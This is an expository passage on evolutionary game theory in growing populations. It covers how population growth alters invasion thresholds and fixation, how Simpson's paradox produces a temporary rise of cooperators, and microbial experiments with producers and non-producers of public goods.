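A population may also grow for reasons unrelated to its members' strategies. In *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016) combined the Fermi process with births that are equally frequent for both types. They started with one mutant in a population of 100 and let the population grow as a power of time. For example, a population that grows as the square root of time goes from 100 at time 1 to 200 at time 4 and 1,000 at time 100.

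The one-third law can fail in a coordination game when the population's size changes. Ashcroft and colleagues simulated square-root growth, with a million runs for each set of parameter values, and found that selection could raise a mutant's chance of takeover even when the invasion barrier x* was at or above one third.

While the population is small, drift is strong and can carry the mutants past the barrier. As the population grows, drift weakens and selection increasingly determines the outcome. Mutants already past the barrier are then less likely to fall back, while those still below it are less likely to cross. If the barrier is low enough, the first effect is larger and growth helps the mutants overall.

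At fixed N, the threshold of one third is the average mutant share over all invasion attempts, including those that end early. Growth gives more weight to the longer attempts, which raises this average towards one half. For a starting population of 100 and square-root growth, the threshold rises from 1/3 to about 0.44 when the first-order calculation includes the changing strength of drift. This result requires selection to remain weak even after the population has grown to several thousand.

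Ashcroft and colleagues found that when selection was weak and the barrier was low, the mutant was most likely to take over if the population grew at an intermediate speed. When the population grew in proportion to time or faster, selection became strong before the mutants could reach the barrier, and they almost always failed.

In a coexistence game, population growth can prevent fixation. When N is fixed, one strategy must eventually disappear because the probability of loss has a positive minimum. If the population grows without limit, that probability can shrink towards zero quickly enough for both strategies to survive indefinitely. In simulations with x* = 0.8, every run lost a strategy when growth was slow. With faster growth, some runs still had both strategies when the simulation stopped at time 20,000, and the number of losses had levelled off long before then.

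### A temporary rise of cooperation

Cooperators can also become more common for a while without any long-run advantage. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, simulated 10,000 separate populations, each founded by a few individuals, on average half cooperators and half defectors. Defectors reproduced faster than cooperators in the same population, but populations with more cooperators grew faster. The share of cooperators across all populations combined first rose and later fell.

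Suppose, for example, that one group starts with 8 cooperators and 2 defectors, and another with 2 cooperators and 8 defectors. In the first group, cooperators multiply tenfold and defectors elevenfold, which gives 80 and 22. In the second, cooperators only double and defectors multiply by 2.25, which gives 4 and 18. The share of cooperators has fallen in both groups, from 80 to 78 per cent and from 20 to 18 per cent, but in the two groups together it has risen from 50 to 68 per cent, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

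Chance creates the necessary differences between groups. If each population has N_0 founders and an average cooperator share of x_0, the first few births spread the shares out with a variance of about x_0(1 − x_0)/N_0. Let a population's birth rate be proportional to 1 + px, where x is its share of cooperators. Faster growth of the more cooperative populations then raises the overall share at a rate of p times this variance. Selection within populations lowers it at a rate of w(1 + px_0)x_0(1 − x_0) if the cost of cooperating is one unit of payoff. The rise therefore occurs if

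wN_0 < p/(1 + px_0),

which is the approximate boundary that Melbinger and colleagues give. For p = 10, x_0 = 0.5 and w = 0.05, the founding groups must have fewer than about 33 members. A more cautious estimate in Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2011), in *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics*, halves this to about 17.

The rise ends because births and deaths continue after the populations have stopped growing. Selection then removes the cooperators, and the average population falls from a peak of several hundred to 100. By contrast, Houchmandzadeh and Vallade, and Constable and colleagues, compare the chances of complete takeover, which depend on the population's whole later course.

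Cremer and colleagues show that a temporary rise in the proportion of cooperators can become permanent if individuals become dormant instead of dying when resources run out. Reproduction then stops, which may keep the proportion above its starting level. Repeated bottlenecks, in which a few survivors found each new population, can also sustain the rise.

### Experiments with microbes

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) tested this mechanism with *E. coli* that either produced a shared substance or only used it. According to *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, they started separate groups from very few cells and observed Simpson's paradox, in which producers became more common overall despite their disadvantage within mixed groups. Melbinger and colleagues took p = 10 from microbial experiments by Chuang's team. At this value, a population of producers alone initially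 grows eleven times as fast as one without producers.

The division into groups is essential because in one well-mixed population everyone shares the benefit of every producer, so no group of producers can outgrow a group of non-producers. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the full cycle as forming groups with different compositions, letting them grow and pooling them again, so cells from different groups mix only between periods of growth. The experiment therefore supports the explanation of the temporary rise but does not test whether noise favours cooperators in a single population.

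Natural groups also don't always differ enough for the paradox to appear. Penn and colleagues found no sign of it in small colonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose producers release molecules that collect iron. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, however, differences between groups arose from the bacteria's dynamics, without an experimenter imposing them. The public good in that study protected cells from being killed, and cooperation could recover after cheaters spread.

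Constable and colleagues also compare their model with an experiment by Maclean and Brandon (2008), in which yeast grew on an agar plate. Non-producers of invertase started at 1 per cent of the population, declined and became undetectable after around 800 generations. This agrees qualitatively with a version of the model in which many small patches exchange few migrants. In that version, large populations of producers both resist invaders and send out more migrants, which doubles the cost at which producers can still be favoured. But cells on a plate interact mainly with their neighbours, so producers may also have benefited from living next to other producers.

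Well-mixed yeast cultures are the closest comparison with a single population, and evidence from them suggests that cooperators persist by keeping part of the benefit they produce rather than through demographic noise. Gore and colleagues mixed a strain that produces invertase with one that cannot. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* attributes the producers' survival to preferential access to the sugar they release. Raj and Saini (2024) later grew producers and non-producers together for about 200 generations (*Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*). Producers became more common, and in every parallel culture they had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably let them keep more of the sugar. Keeping part of the benefit lowers the net cost of producing in a population of any size, whereas demographic noise can offset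 only a cost of order 1/N.
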